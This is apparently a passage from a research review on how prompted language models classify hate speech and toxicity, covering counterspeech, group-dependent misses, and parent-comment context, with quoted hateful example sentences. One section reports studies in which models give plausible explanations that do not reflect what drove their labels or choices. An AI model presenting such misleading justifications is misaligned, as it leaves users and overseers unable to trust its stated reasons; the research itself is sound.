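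Both models also seem to miss comments that score well above the original cut-offs, not just borderline ones. With the stricter thresholds, the different-label score for intent and detail on Civil Comments was 0.30 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Gemini, almost the same as before.

The features are a poor fit for hate speech because they measure whether the author supports or rejects "the described event or topic", while hate speech usually consists of rejecting a group. If the features are read literally, the comment about Somalis should get a high score for distance because it criticises what it describes, and the formula should label it as not hateful. GPT-4.1 didn't score it that way, but another scorer might.

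The prompt for the intent rule doesn't quite match the labels either. According to Zhang and colleagues, the rule corresponds to OpenAI's category for hate, which covers attacks on people because of protected characteristics. Their prompt mentions neither hatred nor protected characteristics. Its question is whether the author endorses or encourages "real-world sensitive behaviours", and a model could reasonably label a contemptuous generalisation about Somalis as encouraging no particular behaviour. The datasets also cover much more than hate speech. In one of the four printed examples, a man asks how to encourage his wife to gain weight until she is over 600 pounds.

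Five people with a background in language processing checked the labels on 200 posts, a sample with extra cases where the rules disagree. Pairs of annotators gave the same intent label 71% of the time, compared with 83% for actionable detail. The formula agreed with the majority's intent label on 84% of posts. It agreed with individual annotators 80% of the time, but this figure is not comparable with the 71% agreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement when only one annotator in a pair answered "uncertain", but they left "uncertain" answers out of the comparison with the formula.

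Hostile comments are rare, so if the formula wrongly labelled 5% of the harmless comments hostile, about four in ten of the hostile labels on Civil Comments would be wrong. A perfect model would then have a measured recall of about 0.6. That would explain only part of the gap between the models' scores on wording and on intent.

Zhang and colleagues also measured recall against the datasets' own human labels, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's scores. Of the Civil Comments that people had marked as attacks on someone's identity, Gemini found 44%, GPT-5.2 45%, Llama 70% and Qwen 88%. This label is the closest in that dataset to hate speech, and the two strongest models again missed the most. The label doesn't involve an intent rule, so the models' trouble with hostility towards groups is probably not specific to prompts about intent. Wang and Song similarly found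 that their models missed plain expressions of dislike for women more often than the same sentences about other groups.

### Using hateful words and mentioning them

The distance score deals with an old distinction in the philosophy of language between using a word and mentioning it. A speaker uses the word "bananas" in "Bananas have a peel" and mentions it in "'Bananas' has seven letters". Similarly, someone who writes that Jews are born greedy uses a slander, while someone who replies that the charge of greed comes from medieval stereotypes mentions it. The two texts share many words, but only the first attacks anybody. Such replies are called counterspeech, and a classifier that reacts to the words will flag them along with the hate they answer.

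Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave three OpenAI models hateful statements and replies to them written by human experts. The models had two zero-shot tasks: to decide whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, and to decide whether it was hate speech. GPT-4, the best of the three, misclassified 20% of the replies as using hateful language in the first task. In the second, it flagged 8.9% of the replies as hate speech and missed 20% of the hateful statements.

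In results that also include misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses, but only 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that confusing mentions with uses also leads to moderation errors. That is plausible, though some replies may just be hard to interpret, which would cause errors in both tasks.

They also report that replies with quotation marks are more likely to be flagged. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of these replies (2 of 7), compared with 7.2% of replies without quotation marks (6 of 83). These counts are too small to support the claim. It would be unfortunate if true, because quotation marks are the clearest sign that an author is repeating someone else's words.

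Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Gligorić and colleagues tried three versions on GPT-4, and their percentages imply a test set of 259 replies:

| Prompt | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 23 | 80.0% |
| Definition of use and mention, with an instruction that mentioning hate is not hateful | 14 | 79.8% |
| Examples of use and mention | 13 | 79.8% |
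| Definition, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 77.6% |

The best prompt contains worked examples, so it isn't zero-shot. The definition and instruction alone removed about two fifths of the false positives and barely increased the amount of hate missed. Most of these label changes are warranted, since the prompt supplied a rule about quoted language that the plain prompt lacked. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could exploit such a rule by disguising hateful posts as counterspeech.

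Small open models did much worse than GPT-4 on posts that quote hate to condemn it. Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 94% of such posts in HateCheck, even though it was the most accurate of their three models. In Dragomir's thesis, Qwen2.5 7B always got 135 such posts wrong.

Newer models do better, at least in English. The balanced accuracy that Wang and Song measured on HateCheck implies that each of their four models wrongly flagged at most about 110 of the 1,165 harmless posts. Qwen2.5 got more than that wrong on counterspeech alone.

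The problem persists in other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) combines new tests modelled on HateCheck in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with an earlier set in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish. It evaluates twelve models without further training, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models were good at recognising threats and slurs, and did worst on the two tests in which a post quotes or refers to hate to condemn it. They also had trouble with negated hate, where a sentence contains a hateful statement and denies it. o3 had the highest F1 in every language, between 80 and 89 out of 100.

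Recognising a mention is hard for models, and identifying what kind of mention it is is harder. Chance and Chang had models choose among eight contexts for each slur, including quotation, counterspeech, sarcasm and discussion of the slur itself. Their longer prompt improved most models' overall accuracy but reduced it for the b-word, the slur on which they had been most accurate. Adding instructions can evidently worsen judgements that a model was already getting right.

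### Stating what the author meant

In all these experiments, the model had to infer the author's intention from the text. No published experiment appears to have stated that intention in a zero-shot prompt (for example, "The author wants to celebrate a Pride picnic") and measured how many hate-speech labels changed.

The nearest precedent is *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which pairs each statement with two contexts, one that makes it offensive and one that makes it harmless. The researchers wrote 50 such examples by hand and used them to generate more, and three people then checked whether the contexts reversed the judgement. The paper shows that context can change the correct label, and it provides test material with human judgements for both versions. But the contexts describe situations rather than intentions, and the labels are for offensiveness, not hate speech.

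Stating the speaker's intention may help by overriding the model's own guesses about it. In the joke experiment by Kim, Son and colleagues, those guesses depended on who was speaking to whom. Nobody has tested whether a stated intention overrides them.

Work on classifiers for chatbot requests also suggests that intent carries useful information. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked people to read 1,275 difficult requests, write a sentence about what each user wanted and judge whether the request was harmful. Two readers agreed on harm with a kappa of 0.55. Their descriptions of the user's aim had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 to each other and 0.50 to those written by Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 is the maximum. So the model was worse than people at inferring intent from the request alone.

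Ferrao and colleagues then had a large model explain the correct labels and trained smaller models on its explanations. The smaller models usually classified requests better when the explanations included the user's intent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that stating the intent helps a classifier. The trained classifiers were not told the intent behind a new request and had to infer it. The people who described the intent had also judged the harm, so a description such as "the user wants to hurt someone" mostly reveals the label. And judging a request to a chatbot involves asking what the user will do with the reply, whereas a hateful post does its harm when people read it.

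Extra information can also make labels less accurate. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a trained classifier that received each post along with background text written by a language model. One post warned people about what becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, does to their lives. With a long passage about groypers attached, the classifier labelled the warning hateful. Adding background text also caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful posts, 3.6% of the test set, that it had caught without the text. Many of these were openly hateful posts with long background text. A prompted model may react differently, but a long account of an author's motives could plausibly cause both kinds of error.

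A direct test would need a few hundred posts, each in several versions with a different sentence about the author added. For the post about "queers taking over the park", one version could say that the author wants to celebrate a Pride picnic, another that the author wants gay people to leave the park, and a third that the author wrote the post on a phone. The third would show how many labels change just because the prompt is longer. Human annotators would have to see the added sentence when they label each version, because otherwise a celebration and an attack would get the same gold label.

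The set would also need posts that are hateful whatever the author claims, such as a call to beat up gay people described as a joke. If adding a friendly intention changed the label to "not hateful" as often for these posts as for ambiguous ones, the model would be following the stated intention without weighing it against the content of the post.

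## The same hostile sentence about different groups

When a prompt doesn't state the author's intention, a model has to infer it from the post, and its inference may depend on whom the post attacks. Wang and Song tested this with sentences that differ only in the target they name.

The sentences come from HateCheck, a suite of 29 tests. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberately misspelt insults. The other eleven cover harmless posts that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Most of the posts come from templates like "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

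Five annotators labelled each post. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the post and every other post made from the same template. They also left out humour and anything whose meaning depends on a conversation. The remaining posts are therefore unusually clear. A typical post has about nine words.

Automatic classifiers once did badly on these posts. When Röttger and colleagues tested four systems around the end of 2020, the best was Perspective, which correctly labeled 89.5% of the hateful posts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.69. The four prompted models that Wang and Song tested all scored above 0.95. Their prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason without defining hate speech, and the temperature was 0.

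### Excess error

Wang and Song used the 421 templates that exist in all seven versions with the same gold label, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each template, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six:

excess error for group g = average over templates of (error on g − average error on the other six groups)

A group's excess error on a template is its error, counted as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, minus the average error for the other six groups. Suppose a model labels "I really can't stand women like you" harmless but catches the other six versions. The excess error on this template is 1 for women and 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 for every other group. If the model also misses the version about immigrants, the figure for women falls to 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. An average excess of 8.3 percentage points over the 325 hateful templates is equivalent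 to missing about 27 sentences only when they are about women.

The measure is relative, so a model that missed every hateful sentence about every group would have an excess error of zero. The results for hateful templates were:

| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Templates whose label depended on the group | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
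| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

The excess for women is statistically distinguishable from zero in every model except MiniMax. MiniMax had the lowest overall accuracy but was the most consistent across groups, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Hy4 missed 32 hateful posts about women, or 1.2% of HateCheck's hateful posts, and correcting all of them would raise its balanced accuracy by only about 0.006.

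Wang and Song write that Hy4 flags these sentences when they are about any group other than women, but their counts contradict this. In 30 templates Hy4 missed the version about women and caught at least one other, and in 15 it did the same with the version about immigrants. Since its labels varied in only about 34 templates, it must have missed both versions in at least about 11.

The gap for women predates prompted models. One classifier that Röttger and colleagues tested correctly labelled 35% of the template posts about women and 69% to 74% of those about each other group. They had trained it on tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). The labellers of those tweets tended to call racist and homophobic terms hateful but sexist ones only offensive. Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as harmless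 in training, so the classifier probably learned part of the gap from these labels. Nobody has shown that today's models acquired the gap the same way, and MiniMax's result suggests that it is avoidable.

### Group hatred or personal dislike

In these examples, Hy4 and GLM attributed a different intent to the same sentence when the group it named changed. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" harmless because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful because it expressed a strong aversion to transgender people as a group. GLM described "I really am just going to murder that woman" as exaggerated frustration with an individual, but called the version about a trans person an explicit threat and hate speech.

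To count such cases, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for phrases that refer to a protected group or characteristic, and for phrases that deny that the post targets a group or describe the post as personal. They counted a template if the model's reason for the missed version about women contained the second kind of phrase and its reason for at least one correctly labelled version contained the first. This happened in 22 of 30 missed templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. Hy4 called the hostility personal in only 4% of its reasons for the versions it labelled correctly.

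Their search pattern makes the contrast somewhat easier to find for women, because it counts the phrase "toward a woman" as personal but has no equivalent for "toward a Muslim". The printed examples don't depend on this phrase, though, and it probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 73% of reasons on missed posts versus 4% on the others.

Some of the label changes might be warranted for "that woman", and perhaps for "women like you", because hostility towards a woman may be more plausibly read as an attack on one person. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an adult, so somebody angry with one person may say "that woman" without meaning anything about women in general. A speaker who says "that trans person" has singled out a characteristic that there was no need to mention. HateCheck labels "She should be killed" harmless because it abuses an individual. This reasoning does not apply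 to "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general and which Hy4 also missed.

The models also didn't consistently distinguish personal abuse from hate speech. All four got the same 26 HateCheck posts wrong. Of these, 24 abuse an individual or an unprotected target, as in "You are human garbage", and all four models labelled them hate speech.

The pattern seems to differ for sentences that can't be read as personal remarks. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on sentences that were all about "all" or "some" members of a group. Sentences about gender groups averaged 0.77 across the systems, higher than those about religious groups (0.74), disabled people (0.72) or migrants (0.69). This fits the idea that the gap for women depends on phrases such as "like you", but the evidence is weak because the gender category covers nine groups and the systems are older.

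People also judge hostility differently depending on its target. In notes for a policy meeting, Facebook (2019) reported research in which people perceived "boys are gross" as less severe than "the trans community is gross", although its rules treated both as violations. According to the notes, women more often received milder attacks, such as insults and expressions of contempt, while men received more of the most severe kind. Hy4's misses included eight statements of strong dislike and three insulting descriptions, so they overlap with the milder attacks that women received more often.

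### Whether the stated reasons explain the labels

A model's explanation of its label doesn't necessarily describe what produced the label. Wang and Song asked for the label first and the reason last. A model that answers in that order writes "non-hateful" before it writes "personal dislike", so the written reason can't have influenced the label. The reason may still reflect something that did, especially in models that use hidden reasoning before they answer.

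Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how informative such explanations are. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from areas such as health, business and ethics, then had other models predict each model's answers to slightly altered versions of the questions. Seeing that model's explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so explanations carry information about how a model decides. But 5% to 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the model's answer to the altered question wrong.

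One of their examples closely resembles the hate-speech case. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been the only reason for the first answer, just as "personal dislike" can't be the only reason for a label that changes when "women" becomes "trans people".

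*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that models can give coherent but misleading justifications for answers that have other causes, such as bias. On that view, Hy4 might flag hostility to women less readily and then write a reason that fits. The label changes would still be real, but telling the model to ignore personal motives wouldn't remove them. An experimenter could test this by adding a sentence such as "The author is talking about women in general" to the prompt. If the personal reading causes the misses, this cue should remove most of them.

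### Adding the definition

Wang and Song tried a different addition to the prompt, HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, and reran all 2,947 versions of the 421 templates with it. The definition covers abuse of a protected group, or of its members "for being a part of that group", and lists sex among the protected characteristics.

Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. These data support the claim that the definition didn't close the gap, but not Wang and Song's stronger claim that the gap was unchanged. The changes for Hy4 and DeepSeek are not statistically significant, but a reduction of about 4 points in either model is within the uncertainty. The contrast in reasons also persisted, in 20 of Hy4's 27 remaining misses and 8 of DeepSeek's 9.

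Like other definitions, this one moved labels in an unwanted direction. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition doesn't list immigrants. The definition does list national origin, and Röttger and colleagues include immigrants under it, but a literal reader could easily conclude that immigration status is something else.

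Wang and Song infer that models follow what a definition excludes more strictly than what it includes, but one model's treatment of one group is limited evidence for this. The definition also contains a clause that supports reading hostility as personal. DeepSeek applied it to "I really am just going to murder that woman", with the explanation that the threat did not target the woman for being a member of a protected group. A definition that specified how to treat hostility towards "women like you" would better test whether models can follow the instruction.

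Some differences in labels between groups would be correct under a platform's rules. Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks and allows criticism of immigration policy. Hy4 classified "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as political commentary. That label would probably be right under Meta's policy, but the same sentence about Muslims would probably break the rule against calls for political exclusion. The policy also allows some cursing at a gender after a romantic break-up. HateCheck gives every version of a template the same label, so a model that applied Meta's rules perfectly would still be marked wrong on some sentences.

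### False alarms and reclaimed slurs

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless posts about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. These rates are not directly comparable because the harmless posts differ between groups. HateCheck has 81 posts with reclaimed slurs: 19 use the n-word, 47 use slurs for gay people, including "queer", and 15 use the b-word. It has none for Muslims, immigrants or disabled people. Of GLM's 13 false positives on posts about Black people, 8 contained reclaimed slurs.

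When Wang and Song compared only the 96 harmless templates that exist for all seven groups, GLM's excess for Black people was 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), or three to four sentences, so a small gap may remain. Most of the apparent bias against posts that mention Black people came from GLM's treatment of reclaimed slurs, which is a separate problem. A cue about the speaker could help with a reclaimed slur, but it would not help a model that fails to flag "Women are just so sickening".

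### Larger models and real comments

Wang and Song tested the gap for women on only four models, all inexpensive versions from Chinese companies suited to bulk labelling. They did not test the strongest models from any company. Some templates are also misspelt copies of others, and Hy4 often missed both the original and the copy. Nine of its 32 misses on women were misspelt variants. The statistical intervals treat templates as separate observations, so they are probably too narrow.

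Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 5,990 real social media comments. Each model answered ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol already had a hatefulness score for each comment, calculated from human ratings. They then estimated how readily each model chose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, after allowing for that score, the question and the model's general strictness:

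log odds of the more hateful answer = comment score − question difficulty − model strictness − answer threshold − target adjustment

If a group's target adjustment is zero, the model rates comments about that group as it rates all others. A positive adjustment means a comment has to be worse to get a high rating. With an adjustment of 0.4, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer are about a third lower.

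Of the 126 adjustments (one for each of nine models and fourteen groups), 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. The models tended to rate comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally more lenient than predicted and the less capable ones harsher. Sachdeva and Boudol do not single out women.

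Sensitivity to the target group therefore also appears in more expensive models and with real comments. But real comments about Muslims differ from real comments about gay people in more than the name of the group, and the comparison depends on human scores that may be biased. If human raters underestimated hostility to Muslims, a model that treated every group alike would appear too harsh on comments about Muslims. The experiment also measured ratings on a scale, so a significant adjustment might not change a yes-or-no label.

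## Showing the model the comment being answered

"I really can't stand women like you" could express contempt for women or anger at one person, and the comment it answers, called the parent comment, may show which. The parent comment is also the easiest context for a platform to supply, because the platform already stores the thread.

Most research on parent comments concerns toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. Toxicity covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion, whether or not it attacks a protected group.

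### How much the parent comment changes people's labels

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowd workers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion title. Their majority labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). The group with context labelled nine of these toxic and four harmless. Without context, raters took "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" as an attack, but the other group could see that the writer was asking how people might interpret a flame on a gay pride emblem. Only the group with context labelled "Pigs Are People Too" toxic, because they could see that it answered a question about a lesbian user.

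In a later study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed raters 10,000 comments from news sites with their parent comments and compared the results with older ratings made without the parent comments. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%, but only 5.3% of the yes-or-no labels changed. In one reply, a commenter asked whether another was revealing "innate bigotry and racism". Of the raters who saw only this reply, 70% called it toxic. None of those who also saw the parent comment did. The parent comment accused an unnamed group of ruining their own country's environment and coming here to do the same.

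The two studies disagree on whether context makes people harsher or more lenient. Only 13 labels changed in the test by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, but a larger sample of theirs also suggests that context makes raters harsher. Raters called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it. Xenos and colleagues compared their new ratings with earlier ones by other people, so the change of raters may explain some of the fall they found. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Menini and colleagues also found a fall in 2021, from 18% of posts labelled abusive to 10% when annotators could see the conversation.

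If the parent comment changes only about one label in twenty, using it perfectly would improve a classifier's overall accuracy only slightly, while misreading it could reduce accuracy much more by causing new errors on the other nineteen.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested prompted models on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Their gold label was "toxic" if at least half of a comment's raters, who had not seen the parent comment, called it toxic. By this standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, given the raters' question and definitions, flagged 22.3%.

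Among the comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word, such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Yue and Vance tested whether the word "you" itself caused the flags by replacing it with "they" in non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a thread. Haiku's flag rate fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Replacing "they" with "you" in comments that contained "they" but not "you" raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

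Some of these label changes might be warranted. Haiku labeled "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic when no rater did, and many readers would agree with Haiku's label. Changing "you" to "they" also turns an insult to the reader into an insult to someone else, and nobody rated the edited versions. But missed insults probably don't explain the whole effect. Among comments from four discussion forums that an older classifier scored as clearly harmless, Yue and Vance found that Haiku was still between 3.8 and 12.7 times as likely to flag those that used "you" three or more times.

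### A false rise in a short thread

This bias distorts any study of how conversations develop, because people address each other more as a thread goes on. Suppose a reader comments under a news article, "The new bike lanes are a waste of money." Someone replies, "They halved my journey to work." A third person asks, "Do you cycle in winter too?" and gets the answer, "You could as well, if you bought yourself decent tyres."

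These comments are at depths 0, 1, 2 and 3. People would probably call all four non-toxic, so their labels are 0, 0, 0, 0. A model that reacts to repeated second-person words might flag only the last one, which gives 0, 0, 0, 1. The trend is the slope of the best-fitting line through the labels:

slope = Σ (depth − mean depth) × label / Σ (depth − mean depth)²

The mean depth is 1.5 and the denominator is 5. The slope is 0 for the human labels and 1.5 / 5 = 0.3 for the model's. In the model's labels, toxicity therefore appears to rise by 30 percentage points with each level of replies, but this rise comes entirely from the model's error.

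Across a million comments, the effect is smaller but has the same cause. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. With each level down, the raters' toxicity scores fell by 0.12 points while Haiku's rose by 0.93, a difference of 1.05 points. In a 5% sample, changing "you" to "they" removed two thirds of the false rise.

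### Adding the parent comment to the prompt

Yue and Vance tested whether seeing the parent comment helps a model recognise "you" as an ordinary part of a reply. Their prompt showed the parent comment first, which the raters had not seen, described it as context and told the model to rate only the reply. Haiku's false rise among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, while Sonnet 5.5's hardly changed (1.41 and 1.42). Qwen2.5 7B had almost no false rise without the parent comment, but one of 0.72 points with it.

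Haiku also flagged more replies overall, 30.9% instead of 22.4%. The 8.5-point increase means at least 8.5% of its labels changed. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because only 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed when Yue and Vance reran the same prompt on a sample of the comments.

The extra flags could still be correct. If a reply is hostile only in context, a model that sees the parent comment should flag it, but that flag would be scored as an error against gold labels made without context. Yue and Vance therefore also compared Haiku with the raters of Xenos and colleagues, who had read the parent comments. These raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, while Haiku, shown the same parent comments, flagged 30.4%, so at most 4% of Haiku's flags can match the raters' labels. The raters may have been too lenient, but it is hard to explain a gap this large that way.

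Pronouns explain less of the false rise once the model sees both comments. In replies where either comment addressed someone, changing "you" to "they" in both removed only 25% of Haiku's false rise. Haiku may be reacting to signs of an argument, such as questions and disagreement, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Instructions did not fix the bias either. Without the parent comment, telling Haiku that addressing someone as "you" is not toxic in itself reduced the share of comments it flagged from 22.2% to 20.4%, but increased the false rise from 1.24 to 1.50 points per level. Letting the model reason at length before answering increased the false rise to 2.07.

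### Whether toxic comments draw toxic replies

The parent comment also affects estimates of how toxicity spreads through a conversation. Yue and Vance measured this with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = share of replies to toxic comments that are toxic / share of replies to non-toxic comments that are toxic

A ratio of 1 means that toxic comments draw toxic replies no more often than other comments do. On the comments that Xenos and colleagues had relabelled, the ratio was 2.48 for raters who had not seen the parent comment and 3.36 for those who had. When the models were shown the parent comment, Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 and Qwen's from 1.70 to 0.98.

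Part of this divergence may reflect how many comments each labeller flagged. A stricter standard for toxicity gives a higher ratio. When Yue and Vance raised the share of raters needed for a toxic label from 30% to 80%, the ratio in the full dataset rose from 1.96 to 3.72. The raters who saw the parent comments flagged very few replies, while Haiku flagged more once it saw the parent comments. The figure of 3.36 is also based on only about 120 toxic replies.

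There is separate evidence that models judge a reply by contrast with its parent. When shown the parent comment, Haiku flagged 73% of the toxic replies to non-toxic comments but 69% of the toxic replies to toxic ones. Qwen's figures were 27% and 17%. Without the parent comment, Haiku did not show this gap (65% and 68%). Models apparently rate the same insult as milder when it answers another insult. That would be a serious fault in a moderator, which should judge whether a reply breaks the rules even if the other person broke them first.

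### Hate speech on Reddit and Gab

Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on conversations from Reddit and Gab, a far-right social network, that Qian and colleagues had collected with hateful keywords in 2019. Annotators had read each whole conversation and marked the posts that were hate speech. Haiku labelled the posts twice, once with the toxicity question and once with a question about attacks based on protected characteristics. These results are for prompts without the parent comment:

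| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that people labelled hateful | 23.6% | 43.3% |
| Posts flagged, toxicity question | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Posts flagged, hate-speech question | 14.8% | 41.0% |
| Non-hateful posts flagged, toxicity question | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| Non-hateful posts flagged, hate-speech question | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| Extra flags on non-hateful posts with "you", toxicity question | 23.7 points | 28.4 points |
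| Extra flags on non-hateful posts with "you", hate-speech question | 2.9 points | 5.9 points |

Many of the posts flagged under the toxicity question are toxic but not hate speech. Asking about hate speech greatly reduced the bias against "you" but did not remove it. By the human labels, the share of hateful posts fell with each level deeper in the conversation, by 2.52 points on Reddit and 1.95 on Gab. By Haiku's labels, it fell about half as fast, by 1.19 and 1.01 points.

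The table also implies that Haiku found about 44% of the hateful posts on Reddit and 78% on Gab. Unlike the annotators, Haiku did not see the conversation, so it may have missed some posts that are hateful only in context. Showing it the parent comment could help with those, even though doing so made the toxicity labels worse.

### Classifiers trained on conversations

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn how much weight to give the parent comment, and several studies report gains from adding context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* summarises some of them. In 2022 Markov and Daelemans improved F1 by 6 points by including earlier replies when classifying Facebook comments about migrants, though their task was to identify the target of the hate. In 2023 Pérez and colleagues gained 2 points on a yes-or-no hate-speech task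 by adding news headlines and earlier comments.

In *Context Matters*, Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain on 153,144 replies from Twitter. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the task, had an F1 of 0.70 with only the reply and 0.82 with the parent tweet and various features of both tweets added. The gain came from features such as counts of abusive words and sentiment scores, some of which describe the reply itself, and apparently not from the parent tweet's wording. With the text of both tweets and no other features, BERT's F1 was still 0.70, and the three simpler classifiers scored lower than with the reply alone. Logistic regression scored 0.91 with the features and no text.

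The labels further weaken this result as evidence about context. They came from Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, and people only spot-checked them. The classifiers were therefore trained to reproduce Perspective's output, which a count of abusive words may predict better than it predicts a person's judgement.

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, avoided this problem by having annotators judge each reply with its parent comment in view, across 7,388 pairs of comments in English and Danish. They then trained each of four language models twice, once with the parent comment and once without it. Including the parent comment lowered F1 on hateful replies for three of the models, in one case from 0.55 to 0.37, and raised F1 for the fourth from 0.65 to 0.67. The test data contained only about 225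 hateful replies, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The models may have made little use of the parent comment. They also had to predict whether a reply agreed with the comment it answered, which is often impossible to tell from the reply alone. Even on this task, adding the parent comment raised F1 by only one or two points in three models and lowered it in the fourth.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues likewise found no evidence that context improved the classifiers they trained. A follow-up study by Xenos and colleagues suggests why. They ran Perspective on comments with and without the parent comment attached. Across all comments, adding the parent made no visible difference. It reduced the error only on comments whose human toxicity score had changed by at least 0.2 when raters saw the context. Such comments are rare, so a test on ordinary comments can miss a real benefit.

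### Background written by a language model

Context can also come from outside the conversation. A tweet may use a code word or refer to a news event that a small classifier doesn't know. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote background information for 21,480 tweets from known hate groups' accounts. Most of the hateful tweets were only implicitly hostile. Gemini had to give objective information about the people, events and implied meanings in each tweet. The prompt did not mention hate speech, which made Gemini less likely to give away the label.

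The background text was on average more than four times as long as the tweet. A trained classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.72 with the tweet alone and 0.75 when it also received the background as a separate input. The gain shrank to one point when the researchers added the background to the end of the tweet, and disappeared when Gemini rewrote the tweet to include the background (0.71). Wikipedia summaries of the people and organisations named in the tweets lowered the score to 0.70.

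Gemini also scored 0.70 when the researchers prompted it to classify the tweets directly, without the background text. It was therefore more useful for supplying information to another classifier than for classifying the tweets itself. This doesn't show that the background text would help Gemini. The text contains only information Gemini already had, although writing it out first might make the model use it. The parent comment, by contrast, gives any model information it could not have had.

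### Why the results differ

| Study | Context added | Type of classifier | Source of the gold labels | Effect of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance | Parent comment | Prompted | Raters without the parent; raters with it for about 9,900 replies | More false positives for Haiku |
| Xenos and colleagues | Parent comment | Trained on comments without context | Raters with the parent | Lower error only on context-sensitive comments |
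| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Parent comment and title | Trained | Raters with the parent and title | No evidence of a gain |
| Dencker and colleagues | Parent comment | Trained | Annotators with the parent | Small, inconsistent changes |
| Alharthi and colleagues | Parent tweet and features of both tweets | Trained | Perspective | Large gain, but not from the parent's text alone |
| *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* | Background written by Gemini | Trained | Existing labels for single tweets | Gain of up to 3 points |

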